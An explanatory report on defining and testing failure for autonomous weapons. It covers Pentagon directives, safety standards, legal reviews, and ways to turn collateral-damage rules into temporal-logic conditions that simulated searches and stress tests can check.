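The Department of Defense defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality, or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The causes it lists include coding errors, jamming, decoys and operators' mistakes. Under this definition, a drone that kills a family while working exactly as designed may not have failed, even though one that crashes harmlessly in a field has.

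A second definition, that of "unintended engagement", deals more directly with harm. The term means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to find and destroy the officer's truck from the earlier example. If the drone hits a baker's van instead, that is an unintended engagement. A simulator can detect this easily because it records what every vehicle really is.

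Suppose the drone finds the right truck beside the open-air market, and the explosion injures 12 traders. The tester can count the injured but can't tell from the directive whether 12 is too many. The law of war sets no fixed number, and a casualty threshold in the rules of engagement would only determine who must approve the strike. The commander's intent might just be "minimise civilian casualties", which has no cutoff.

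Even the baker's van becomes a hard case if the tester records the commander's intention in the wrong form. The commander wants to hit a military truck, but the drone's software may represent the truck as a vehicle of a certain length, shape and temperature, and the van may match that description. If the tester treats the description as the intended target, a strike on the van passes. The better reading is that the strike fails, because the definition refers to what commanders and operators intended.

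The directive also doesn't define an acceptable level of failure. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and it doesn't mean never engaging targets. The clarification is sensible, because a weapon that never fires would pass almost any safety test.

### What the tests have to establish

The department requires "rigorous" verification and realistic testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon meets several conditions, some of which are much easier to check than others.

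| Requirement (2023 text) | What a tester could check in a trace | Limit on civilian harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions as anticipated against an enemy who adapts | Whatever the weapon's own specification defines | None |
| Completes engagements within the intended time and area, or else stops or gets more input from an operator | Time and place of each detonation, and any stop or request | None |
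| Is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures | How often the weapon strikes something unintended | Included, but without a number |

The rule on time and area is the most precise. If a commander limits a weapon to 30 minutes and a square four kilometres across, a detonation in minute 31 breaks the rule unless an operator has agreed to it. But the rule doesn't protect anyone inside the square during those 30 minutes, so a drone that destroys a school bus there in minute 10 hasn't broken it.

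New autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, the officials must verify that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for "risks to non-targets". The second review has no matching requirement, although by then test results should be available to measure those risks. The officials must check that the tests assessed the weapon's performance, reliability, effectiveness and suitability to a standard that reflects the consequences of an unintended engagement. They also need a completed legal review.

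The directive doesn't give a number, but one may exist elsewhere. The department's research and engineering chief is responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, as well as metrics for developmental testing. A particular weapon's requirements, which are often secret, could include a maximum rate of misidentification.

Parts of the directive support the kind of search that falsification involves. Testing must include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". When engineers change the software after the first operational tests, testers must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible to check that critical safety features still work. A search could do much of this work if someone first wrote down what counts as unsafe.

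Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles or drones, and weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't cover the separate section on testing, so a waiver shouldn't remove the duty to test.

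Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said at a press briefing in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and doesn't cover science and technology work (Breaking Defense). Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about policies and processes, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both descriptions fit the text, which mainly specifies who must review a weapon and what kinds of evidence they need.

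### Guidance beyond the directive

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued DoDM 5000.101, a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Such manuals govern how testers plan, run and report tests, while the figures a weapon must reach normally come from its own requirements. Operational testers traditionally judge whether ordinary troops can accomplish the mission with the weapon (effectiveness) and whether they can keep it working in the field (suitability). Neither term refers to civilians, although a programme could include a limit on civilian harm in its definition of the mission.

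According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department already uses. This could help if it produced comparable error rates. But a model's error rate isn't enough to determine a weapon's casualty rate, because the harm also depends on the warhead and on who is nearby.

Much of the pressure on testers is to work faster. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), GAO, Congress's audit office, compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the iterative methods of leading companies and made 13 recommendations, partly to speed up acquisition. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 GAO report that found projects don't always adhere closely to those guidelines. Some of the projects GAO surveyed were for target recognition.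 Adding a casualty limit to the guidelines would therefore achieve little unless someone checked that projects met it.

The scope of the rules is also in dispute. CSIS argues that people still apply the directive mainly to drones and munitions, while software increasingly combines sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike. It wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would go further in one respect by extending the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

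The difference matters for cases like Minab. Software that recommends a target for a person to approve doesn't meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, or CSIS's broader one. The House proposal could cover such software, in which case testers might have to measure how often it recommends a school, even though the missile that hits the school doesn't choose its own target.

### A safety standard with numbers

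The Department of Defense also requires designers of these weapons to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety. The 2012 text of that standard classifies each hazard by how bad the result could be and how likely it is. "Catastrophic" is the worst of four categories and includes any accident that could kill someone or cause at least $10 million in losses. An appendix gives example figures for the likelihood over the life of one item:

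| Probability of a fatal accident | Label | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 or more | Frequent | High |
| From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Probable | High |
| From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Occasional | High |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Remote | Serious |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Improbable | Medium |

Suppose a single-use drone has a 1 in 500 chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for its target and killing someone. That risk is rated "high," and the service's top acquisition official has to approve it. If engineers reduce the chance to 1 in 2,000, the rating drops to "serious," and a more junior executive can accept the risk. Like the casualty threshold at Level 5, the rating determines who has to approve the risk but doesn't forbid it. The improved drone's chance of a fatal mistake counts as "remote," but if the military used 10,000 of these drones, it should expect about five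 fatal mistakes.

The safety standard covers malfunctions and mistakes, which the collateral damage procedure assumes won't happen. But the standard has no effects radii, and it puts an accident that kills one person in the same category as one that kills 150. The procedure includes distances and a count of expected casualties, but not the probability that the weapon will select the wrong target.

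The standard also covers accidents, which it defines as unintentional death, injury or damage. The baker's van clearly qualifies. The 12 injured traders are a less obvious case, because planners may have foreseen their injuries and gone ahead anyway. A tester using only the safety standard could therefore miss the harm that the collateral damage procedure was designed to estimate.

The probabilities are hard to use for software, because the standard warns that estimating how likely a single software function is to fail is difficult at best and can't be done from historical data. The standard therefore classifies software by how much control it has. If software can operate dangerous hardware and nobody could intervene in time to prevent a fatal accident, it belongs in the most demanding class. Engineers must then analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth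 safety testing. The standard specifies how much of this work they must do, but not a failure rate that the software must achieve.

### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a member but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. For autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

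Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, US reviewers mainly ask whether a specific rule bans the type of weapon, whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could use it in accordance with distinction and proportionality. The balloon bombs that Japan released to drift across the Pacific in the Second World War are a standard example of an indiscriminate weapon.

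Test data matter most for the last question. In a 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told reviewers to consider a weapon's accuracy, its failure rate, the area it affects, and whether its users can confine the effects to the target. The guide sets no passing score for any of these.

A collateral damage estimate isn't normally part of a legal review. The estimate concerns one strike, with a known warhead, target and surroundings, while a reviewer considers everything the weapon is likely to do. An ordinary 500-pound bomb can pass legal review and still be unlawful to drop on a particular street. The same tests may supply data for both the estimate and the review, because an analyst's effects radius and a reviewer's assessment of accuracy both depend on where the weapon lands.

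This division of labour works because people usually assess the street before each attack, but an autonomous weapon may choose the street after launch. Its reviewers therefore have to ask whether it can distinguish targets from civilians in the places where forces will use it, which is partly an engineering question. Backstrom and Henderson argued in *New Capabilities in Warfare* (2012) that lawyers, engineers and operators need to cooperate on reviews as weapons become more complex. They noted that secrecy makes this difficult because participants may not have access to the same information.

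Systems that learn create a further problem, because a review applies to the version that people tested. If engineers retrain a drone's recognition software on new images, its overall accuracy could rise from 96 to 97 percent while the share of ambulances it mistakes for military trucks rises from 1 to 4 percent. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review when algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones, but it doesn't define "substantially".

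A more concrete requirement would be for targeting algorithms to recognise protected emblems, such as the red cross on an ambulance. An article on Just Security argues for this and calls it "an achievable first step". Testers could measure how often a system misses an emblem at a given distance or in poor light. The article acknowledges that enemies may misuse emblems or tamper with training data, and that aid organisations use many other logos. Most civilians don't wear an emblem, so this requirement wouldn't protect them.

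### The talks in Geneva

No international standard defines what counts as failure for an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Before the 2026 review conference of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the campaign group Article 36 urged states to start negotiating a legal instrument.

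The convention's members had already asked a group of government experts, which meets in Geneva, to formulate elements of an instrument before that conference. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

Earlier documents suggest what an instrument might contain. In a 2023 report adopted by consensus, the experts wrote that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The ICRC, which opposes leaving proportionality judgments to machines, had asked for more in 2021. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to situations where no civilians are present.

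The limits on area and duration resemble the Department of Defense's rule on time and area, and a tester could check them in the same way. The limits on target type would also count some strikes within the permitted area and time as failures. For example, a drone allowed to attack only tanks would fail if it hit a bus anywhere. But the 2023 report gives no figures for maximum area, number of hours or distance from civilians, so each state or commander would have to choose them.

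## Can the procedure be rewritten as conditions that a simulated strike can break?

Most of the procedure can be rewritten this way. The distance rule and the casualty threshold become signed numbers, and the rules on identification, fuzing and approval become mostly yes-or-no checks. These conditions would give testers limits on civilian harm, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lacks. Nobody seems to have published such a translation, so the conditions below are new. They are based on the 2015 instruction, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff have not endorsed them.

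Some researchers have proposed putting similar rules inside the weapon. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes software that would check each lethal action against coded constraints. If the action broke one, the software would block it, then notify the robot's planning system and the operator. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers later proposed a framework for building humanitarian law into military AI, based on the steps commanders take before assigning forces to a target. Such software can check a strike only against data the weapon has collected or been given, while a tester can use the simulator's full record, including a house that the weapon never detected.

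Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) study how to combine several measures of ethical harm when a computer runs large numbers of military scenarios, in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. They assume that someone has already found acceptable measures. The conditions below are candidates for those measures.

### Distance at detonation

The first condition is that no collateral object may be inside the effects radius when the weapon explodes. With d for the distance at that moment and R for the radius:

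distance margin = d − R, which must not be negative

A margin of exactly zero passes, because a call is still low when the distance equals the radius.

Suppose a small autonomous drone is chasing an enemy vehicle that is driving straight towards a house. The drone's warhead has an effects radius of 40 metres (invented, like the other radii here), and its orders allow it to attack only if the strike would get a low call at Level 3. The vehicle is 90 metres from the house and moving at 15 metres per second when the drone commits, after which it can't call off the attack. The warhead explodes 4 seconds later.

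| Seconds after commitment | Distance from vehicle to house | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 m | +50 m |
| 1 | 75 m | +35 m |
| 2 | 60 m | +20 m |
| 3 | 45 m | +5 m |
| 4 (detonation) | 30 m | −10 m |

A tester who checked the distance at commitment would record a pass, because the house is then 50 metres outside the radius. But the target is moving, so the result depends on the distance at detonation, when the house is 10 metres inside the radius and the run fails.

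If there are several collateral objects, each has its own margin, and the strike's margin is the smallest of them. In the command post example, with a delay fuze, the house and the market both have a margin of +20. If the market were 110 metres away, its margin and the strike's margin would both be −10.

That −10 would not always mean someone had broken the procedure, because the strike could still get a low call at Level 5. The distance condition should therefore cover only the objects that the analyst treated as outside the radius when making the call. The market belongs under the casualty condition if the analyst had already counted it in the casualty estimate.

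#### Where to measure from

The Joint Chiefs measure the radius from the target or the aimpoint, and it already includes an allowance for ordinary misses. A simulation trace also records where the weapon exploded. A tester who measures the full radius from that point counts the ordinary miss twice.

Suppose the market is 125 metres from the aimpoint. The 120-metre radius is the sum of 107 metres for debris and 10 for total error, rounded up. The table compares three ways of scoring two misses toward the market, one of 8 metres and one of 60 metres after a guidance failure.

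| Measured from | Radius | Margin after 8 m miss | Margin after 60 m miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aimpoint | 120 m | +5 m | +5 m |
| Explosion | 120 m | −3 m | −55 m |
| Explosion | 107 m | +10 m | −42 m |

Measuring from the aimpoint shows whether the planned strike fitted the procedure, but it can't detect a guidance failure. Measuring from the explosion, with the total error removed, shows whether the market was actually in the hazard zone. A tester needs both measurements, but should avoid measuring from the explosion with the total error left in, because that fails a bomb for landing within its normal scatter.

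The tester also has to decide whether to count the passers-by whom the procedure leaves out. The tester could check the condition twice, first for the places on the map and then for every civilian. A run that fails only the second check shows a danger to people but not a breach of the procedure.

### Casualties

The second condition uses the Level 5 estimate, which multiplies the affected floor area by the population density and a casualty factor:

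casualty margin = casualty threshold − casualty estimate, which must not be negative

The tester uses the estimate for the time when the weapon explodes. A strike on the command post is expected to cause 12 casualties by day and none by night. With a threshold of 5, the margin is −7 by day and +5 by night. The tester can therefore use the condition to detect a breach of a "night attack only" restriction.

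The margin causes problems when the tester recalculates the estimate for slightly different strikes. Suppose the aimpoint of a daytime strike moves towards the market in small steps. The next table gives each estimate both without rounding and using the official worksheet.

| Radius reaches into market by | Unrounded estimate | Margin | Worksheet estimate | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
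| 0 m | 0 | +5.0 | 0 | +5 |
| 0.5 m | 0.7 | +4.3 | 3 | +2 |
| 2 m | 2.6 | +2.4 | 3 | +2 |
| 3 m | 3.9 | +1.1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 m | 5.2 | −0.2 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 m | 6.6 | −1.6 | 8 | −3 |

The worksheet's casualty estimate changes in steps for three reasons. First, the analyst rounds the affected share of the market to a multiple of 5 percent (here, the nearest one). Second, the worksheet has no entry below 5 percent, so a market that the radius barely touches adds 2.4 casualties. Third, the analyst rounds the total up to a whole number.

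Between 0.5 and 2 metres the worksheet margin doesn't change, so a computer search couldn't detect that it was getting closer to a violation. The unrounded margin falls steadily, but at 4 metres it indicates a violation where the worksheet gives a pass. A tester can therefore steer the search with the unrounded margin and judge each run with the worksheet.

This doesn't remove the jump in the casualty factor at half the radius, which took the margin from +3 to −3 when the house moved by one metre. The jump is part of the rule, not a result of rounding. But the search could also track the distance to the halfway line, d − R/2. For a house 75 metres away and a radius of 120 metres, this is +15 metres, and it falls to zero as the house reaches the line.

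#### Choosing the threshold

The tester has to supply the threshold. The closest existing use of the US threshold in a test is in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), which ran 90 simulated crises in which language models, since superseded, played nations. The paper gave strikes on civilian and dual-use targets an expected number of casualties, modelled on that threshold. The average expected casualties for the strikes each model chose ranged from 17.6 for Google's Gemini-2.5 to 28.4 for Meta's LLaMA-3.1.

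These averages are scores with no level that counts as a failure, and an average doesn't show how harmful the worst strike was. For example, nine strikes with 10 expected casualties each and one with 86 also average 17.6. Drinkall separately recorded the most harmful strike in each simulation. Subtracting that strike's expected casualties from a threshold would give a margin, and a negative margin would count as a failure. With a threshold of 30, the strike with 86 expected casualties would have a margin of −56.

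The threshold could also depend on the target. *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023) suggests a "price tag" for conventional wars of attrition: people would decide in advance how much collateral damage is acceptable for each kind of military hardware. If the limit were 5 casualties for a missile launcher and 0 for a supply truck, a strike expected to harm 3 civilians would pass against the launcher but fail against the truck. This is closer to proportionality than a single limit for every target because it takes some account of military value. It still doesn't account for circumstances, such as whether the launcher is about to fire or has been out of use for a year.

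### What has to happen before release

The remaining conditions concern the order of events. The weapon must not release unless:

1. someone has positively identified the target;
2. a collateral damage estimate exists and is still current;
3. the warhead, the fuze and any mandatory heading match the estimate;
4. someone with the authority that the call requires has approved the strike.

The Joint Chiefs require identification twice, once while planners are developing the target and again before the attack, so a trace with only the first should fail. A trace with both can still involve the wrong target, because this condition requires only that someone has made the identification. The tester should therefore add a separate condition that the identification is correct, which the simulator has the information to check.

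"Current" is harder to define. The Joint Chiefs call estimates "perishable" but give no general expiry time. A tester can at least write a condition for casualty estimates based on people's observed routines, because those estimates are valid only while the target remains identified. If the vehicle disappears behind a warehouse and the drone loses track of it, such an estimate is invalid until someone identifies the vehicle again. A fixed limit, such as 10 minutes, would be easier to check and would show how many minutes a strike was within or over it, but the tester would have to invent the number.

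#### Lapses that require disclosure

Some lapses do not stop a strike. Under the 90-day imagery rule, for example, an older image requires only a warning to the commander. A condition that failed every strike planned with a 100-day-old image would be stricter than the procedure. The correct condition is that either the image is less than 90 days old or someone has warned the commander.

The Joint Chiefs likewise require that the commander be told, either aloud or on the estimate's graphic, about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any technique the analyst has relied on to reduce the harm. The rule allows uncertain assumptions as long as they are disclosed.

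#### Fuze, heading and approval

A low call usually permits the chosen warhead or one with a smaller radius, so this part of the condition has a numerical margin:

warhead margin = radius used in the estimate − radius of the warhead released

The fuze setting is either right or wrong, but the burial that a delay fuze is meant to achieve can be measured as a margin. For a strike on open ground, the simulator could record how far the warhead's tail is below the surface. A tail 0.3 metres down gives +0.3, and one sticking out by 0.2 metres gives −0.2. This check is stricter than the procedure, which assumes that weapons work as designed, because it would detect a bomb that had the right fuze setting but hit rock and stopped before it was buried.

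If the analyst recommended a heading between 90 and 120 degrees and the weapon came in at 125, the margin is −5 degrees. The tester should record this as a warning if the heading is optional and as a failure if it is mandatory.

Approval depends on the collateral damage call and on who holds delegated authority. The tester has to write any delegations and self-defence exceptions into the scenario, or the search will report strikes as violations when the real orders would allow them.

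### Writing the conditions in signal temporal logic

Plain English leaves room for mistakes about timing. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, defines the logic's basic statement as a claim that some quantity calculated from the trace is at least zero at a given moment. A few symbols combine these statements, and each symbol has a rule for calculating the margin, called "robustness".

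| Symbol | Meaning | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f ≥ 0 | The quantity f is not negative | The value of f |
| ¬A | A is false | Minus the margin of A |
| A ∧ B | A and B are both true | The smaller of the two margins |
| A ∨ B | At least one of A and B is true | The larger of the two margins |
| A → B | If A is true, so is B | The larger of minus A's margin and B's margin |
| G A | A is true at every moment of the run | The smallest margin during the run |
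| F A | A is true at some moment of the run | The largest margin during the run |

The distance condition becomes:

G (detonation → d − R ≥ 0)

The condition is that whenever the weapon explodes during the run, the nearest collateral object is not inside the radius. Detonation has no natural margin, so the tester has to assign one, here +1,000 at the moment of the explosion and −1,000 at all other times.

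For the vehicle heading towards the house, the margin from 0 to 3 seconds is the larger of +1,000 and the distance margin, which is +1,000. At 4 seconds it is the larger of −1,000 and −10, which is −10. The symbol G takes the smallest of these values, so the margin for the whole run is −10 metres. The earlier distances don't affect the result because the weapon hadn't exploded yet.

The size of the invented number matters. If the tester used +1 and −1 instead, the margin at detonation would be the larger of −1 and −10, which is −1, and every violation deeper than one metre would have that same margin.

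The rule on old images becomes:

G (estimate issued → (89 − image age ≥ 0 ∨ commander informed))

The number is 89 because an image less than 90 days old is at most 89 whole days old. For an image 100 days old, the first part in the inner brackets is −11. If nobody has informed the commander, the second part is −1,000, so the margin is −11 and the estimate breaks the rule. If somebody has, the second part is +1,000 and the estimate passes.

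The conditions on release become:

G (release → (identified ∧ current ∧ matched ∧ approved))

Each word in the inner brackets stands for a state that the simulator switches on and off. "Approved" switches on when the right person approves and off if that approval lapses. If any of the four states is off at release, the margin is −1,000.

The logic also has an "until" symbol, U, but writing "no release until approval" as (¬release) U approved would give wrong results in two cases. The formula is true only if approval eventually happens, so if nobody ever approved the strike and the weapon correctly held its fire, the run would count as a violation. The formula would also be satisfied permanently once the first approval arrived, even if that approval lapsed a minute later.

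#### Combining the conditions

A tester could join all the conditions with ∧ and search for a violation of any of them. The logic would then use the smallest margin, even though the margins are in different units. If the distance margin is +20 metres and the casualty margin is +3 people, the search works only on casualties, because 3 is less than 20. It helps to divide each margin by its limit. With a 40-metre radius and a threshold of 5 people, the margins become 0.5 for distance and 0.6 for casualties, so the distance margin is now the smaller one. Running a separate search for each condition is simpler but takes more computing.

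Akay and colleagues combine measures differently, weighting each by how much it varies between situations. They reason that casualties contribute little to the decision if they are high in every scenario, and so should get less weight. That makes sense for choosing between options, since a measure that is the same for all of them can't separate them. It would be a poor way to define failure, because the harm from a weapon that always harmed many civilians could be almost ignored. A weighted average also lets a good result cancel a bad one. Distance margins of −10 metres for one house and +30 for another average +10, even though the first house is inside the radius.

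### Smooth margins and steps

*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that if the basic quantities change gradually with the recorded signals, so does the margin of the whole formula. Taking the smaller or larger of two numbers can put a kink in the margin but not a jump. If an aimpoint moves away from a house and towards a market, the overall margin rises while the house's margin is the smaller of the two, then falls once the market's margin is smaller, with no sudden drop at the changeover.

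The conditions on collateral damage only partly meet that requirement:

| Condition | Unit of margin | How the margin changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | Metres | Gradually, unless the warhead, fuze or building type changes |
| Casualties, by worksheet | People | In steps |
| Casualties, unrounded | People | Gradually, except at the halfway line or a change from day to night |
| Age of image | Days | Gradually, until someone informs the commander |
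| Heading | Degrees | Gradually |
| Burial of warhead | Metres | Gradually |
| Identification, fuze setting, approval | None | Only between pass and fail |

Some of the yes-or-no conditions depend on the time between two events, which can serve as a margin. If approval arrives 8 seconds before release, the margin is +8 seconds, and a search can add radio delays until the margin reaches zero. Identification has no such margin unless the weapon outputs a confidence score, and that score could be high even when the identification is wrong.

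Even the distance margin can jump for a reason unrelated to the formula, because a small change in the scenario can produce a very different trace. If the vehicle starts half a second later, the drone might lock on to a different vehicle next to a different house. The proof doesn't cover such a jump because it applies only to small changes in the trace.

### Searching for a violation

With a numerical margin, falsification means finding the lowest value. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that the margin usually has kinks and several low points. Testers therefore tend to use methods that don't need a slope. One such method, simulated annealing, changes a scenario at random and keeps changes that lower the margin. It sometimes also accepts a change that raises the margin, especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck at a low point that isn't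 the lowest.

The search can still get stuck. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) reports experiments with simulated annealing on requirements with known violations. The researchers chose requirements that the method broke in 55 to 90 percent of attempts, so it missed a known violation in the other 10 to 45 percent. They treated a search as stalled after 300 tries without a lower margin. Weapons testers should run many searches from different starting points.

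In the example of the vehicle and the house, suppose the search can change only the vehicle's speed. With 4 seconds between commitment and detonation:

distance margin = 90 − (4 × speed) − 40

| Speed | Distance margin | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m/s | +30 m | Pass |
| 10 m/s | +10 m | Pass |
| 12.5 m/s | 0 m | Pass |
| 13 m/s | −2 m | Fail |
| 15 m/s | −10 m | Fail |
| 20 m/s | −30 m | Fail |

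The margin falls from +30 to +10 when the speed rises from 5 to 10 metres per second, so the search continues at a higher speed. Engineers can also use the result. If they shortened the time between commitment and detonation from 4 seconds to 3, the vehicle at 15 metres per second would still be 45 metres from the house at detonation, and the strike would pass by 5 metres.

#### Adaptive stress testing

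A search for the lowest margin tends to find extreme scenarios, which may be so unlikely that nobody needs to fix them. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely violation instead. A learning program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as other vehicles, the weather or sensor noise, and receives a reward for each run. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the standard reward, which has three parts:

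- a bonus if the run ends in a failure;
- a penalty if it ends without one, equal to the "miss distance", or how far the run was from failing;
- at every other step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance that the program chose.

The second part uses the margin as a penalty. A run that ends with the house 20 metres outside the radius would get a penalty of 20, and one that ends with it 2 metres outside would get 2, so the program learns which runs came close to breaking the condition. The third part penalises rare events more than common ones. If one in 10 vehicles on that road drives at about 13 metres per second, choosing that speed loses 2.3 points. If one in 1,000 drives at 20, choosing that speed loses 6.9. Both speeds break the distance condition and earn the same bonus, so the program scores higher by choosing 13, even though 20 puts the explosion much closer to the house.

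Sitorus and colleagues tested a ship's collision-avoidance system by letting a program steer several other ships into its path. The program didn't need access to the system's internal workings, which would also help in testing a weapon whose manufacturer keeps its software secret. It still worked when the researchers replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version. An earlier design with a single hostile ship had found only near-collisions, so such a program can miss failures because the tester has given it too little to control. A weapon tester might let the program control the target's driver, civilian traffic and radio delays at once.

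The researchers also had to keep the other ships' behaviour believable. In some earlier work, the program changed a ship's course at short, fixed intervals, which could result in the ship unrealistically chasing its victim. The researchers instead let the program set a new waypoint only after the ship had reached the last one, and each waypoint had to bring the ship closer to its destination. The equivalent mistake in a weapon test would be a simulated truck that always turns towards the nearest school, but in war a driver who knows the distance rule might do that. Using probabilities from ordinary traffic could therefore cause the program to miss a tactic that a real enemy would use.

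#### Bad decisions and bad luck

A search can find violations that the weapon could not reasonably have avoided. In the original example, though, the vehicle was already driving towards the house at 15 metres per second when the drone committed. The drone could have predicted the −10 with simple arithmetic, so it should not have committed.

If the vehicle is instead moving at 5 metres per second when the drone commits, and the driver then accelerates at 5 metres per second squared, it travels the same total of 60 metres. The original speed accounts for 20 metres and the acceleration for another 40. The margin at detonation is again −10, but a prediction that assumed constant speed would have been +30.

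To separate the two cases, the tester can add a condition on the decision itself. With v for the vehicle's speed at commitment, t for the time to detonation, and a for the acceleration that the weapon should allow for:

decision margin = distance at commitment − v × t − ½ × a × t² − R

The first vehicle fails even if a is zero. For the second, the margin is +6 metres if a is 3 and −10 metres if a is 5. The Joint Chiefs don't say how hard a driver might accelerate, so a tester would attribute the second failure to the driver if they chose 3 and to the weapon if they chose 5.

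## What would a search for violations prove, and what would it miss?

A search for violations can prove that a simulated weapon sometimes breaks the procedure, but it can't show how often that would happen in use. A weapon that never breaks the procedure can also still kill civilians.

### Following the procedure and avoiding harm

For every run, a tester can ask whether the weapon followed the procedure and whether civilians were harmed. In the table, a small autonomous drone with a 40-metre effects radius has permission to attack one enemy truck. The radius and the other weapon figures here are invented.

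| Procedure followed? | Civilians harmed? | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | The drone identifies the truck and hits it 90 metres from the nearest house. The road is empty. |
| Yes | Yes | The drone makes the same attack, but a family walks round a bend after it has committed. The explosion injures two of them. |
| No | No | The drone loses the truck behind a warehouse and attacks the first truck to come out, without identifying it again. It happens to be the right one, and the road is empty. |
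| No | Yes | The drone loses the truck and attacks in the same way, but a farmer is driving the truck that comes out. The farmer dies. |

The drone does the same thing whether or not the family appears, and whether the enemy or the farmer drives out first, so only luck determines which runs cause harm.

If testers looked only at harm, they would pass the drone that skipped the identification at the warehouse but happened to be right, and the fault would stay in its software. Checking only the procedure would rightly pass the drone that followed the rules but injured the family, but it wouldn't show how often such attacks injure passers-by. Engineers can fix the software that skipped the identification, but protecting the family takes a stricter rule, such as a ban on attacks near busy roads.

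A harmless breach can still matter. The drone at the warehouse would have used the same warhead on the farmer. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues suggest in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that even a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under some conditions if its actual impact is negligible. That could be true of a weapon confined to an empty stretch of sea, but it doesn't excuse the drone.

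A search that rewards only harm also tends to find accidents that the tested system didn't cause. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a program steered pedestrians near a simulated self-driving car until the car hit one. In two of the three scenarios the pedestrian was to blame, so the crash didn't show how to improve the car. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a remedy, which was to reward the program for making the car break formal rules of safe driving. In most of the resulting runs, the car spent more than a quarter of the time breaking those rules. A weapons tester could run one search for breaches of the procedure and another for harm.

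### What one bad run can refute

"No release without identification" is a claim about every run, so a single counterexample refutes it, however unlikely that run was.

The 10 percent standard behind the effects radii is a claim about a rate, so it may still hold if one simulated explosion seriously wounds a person at the edge of the radius. Five such wounds in 50 random runs would not be surprising if the true rate were just under 10 percent. Ten would be good evidence against the standard, because a rate of 10 percent would produce at least that many only about 2.5 percent of the time.

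### How many clean runs support a rate

Supporting a claim about a rate also takes many runs. If the true rate were 10 percent, each random run would have a 90 percent chance of ending without a serious wound. The chance of a long series of clean runs would be:

28 clean runs: 0.9²⁸ = 0.052

29 clean runs: 0.9²⁹ = 0.047

After 29 runs without a violation, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below 10 percent. This means a weapon with a rate of 10 percent or more would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a record. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below a limit p, the tester needs ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) runs without a violation, rounded up, which is 299 for a limit of 1 percent.

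| Limit to support, at 95 percent confidence | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent (people in the open, Levels 1 to 3) | 29 | 46 |
| 1 percent (building damage, Level 4) | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1 percent (friendly troops) | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in a million (test ranges) | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

Engineers call the version without failures zero-failure testing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains that the simplest approach assumes every run has the same chance of failing. The number of runs required grows quickly for safety-critical systems. The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, for example, had a target failure probability of 1 in 10,000 each time it had to act. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*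 (2022) reports that it takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests to be 99 percent confident that the system meets this target.

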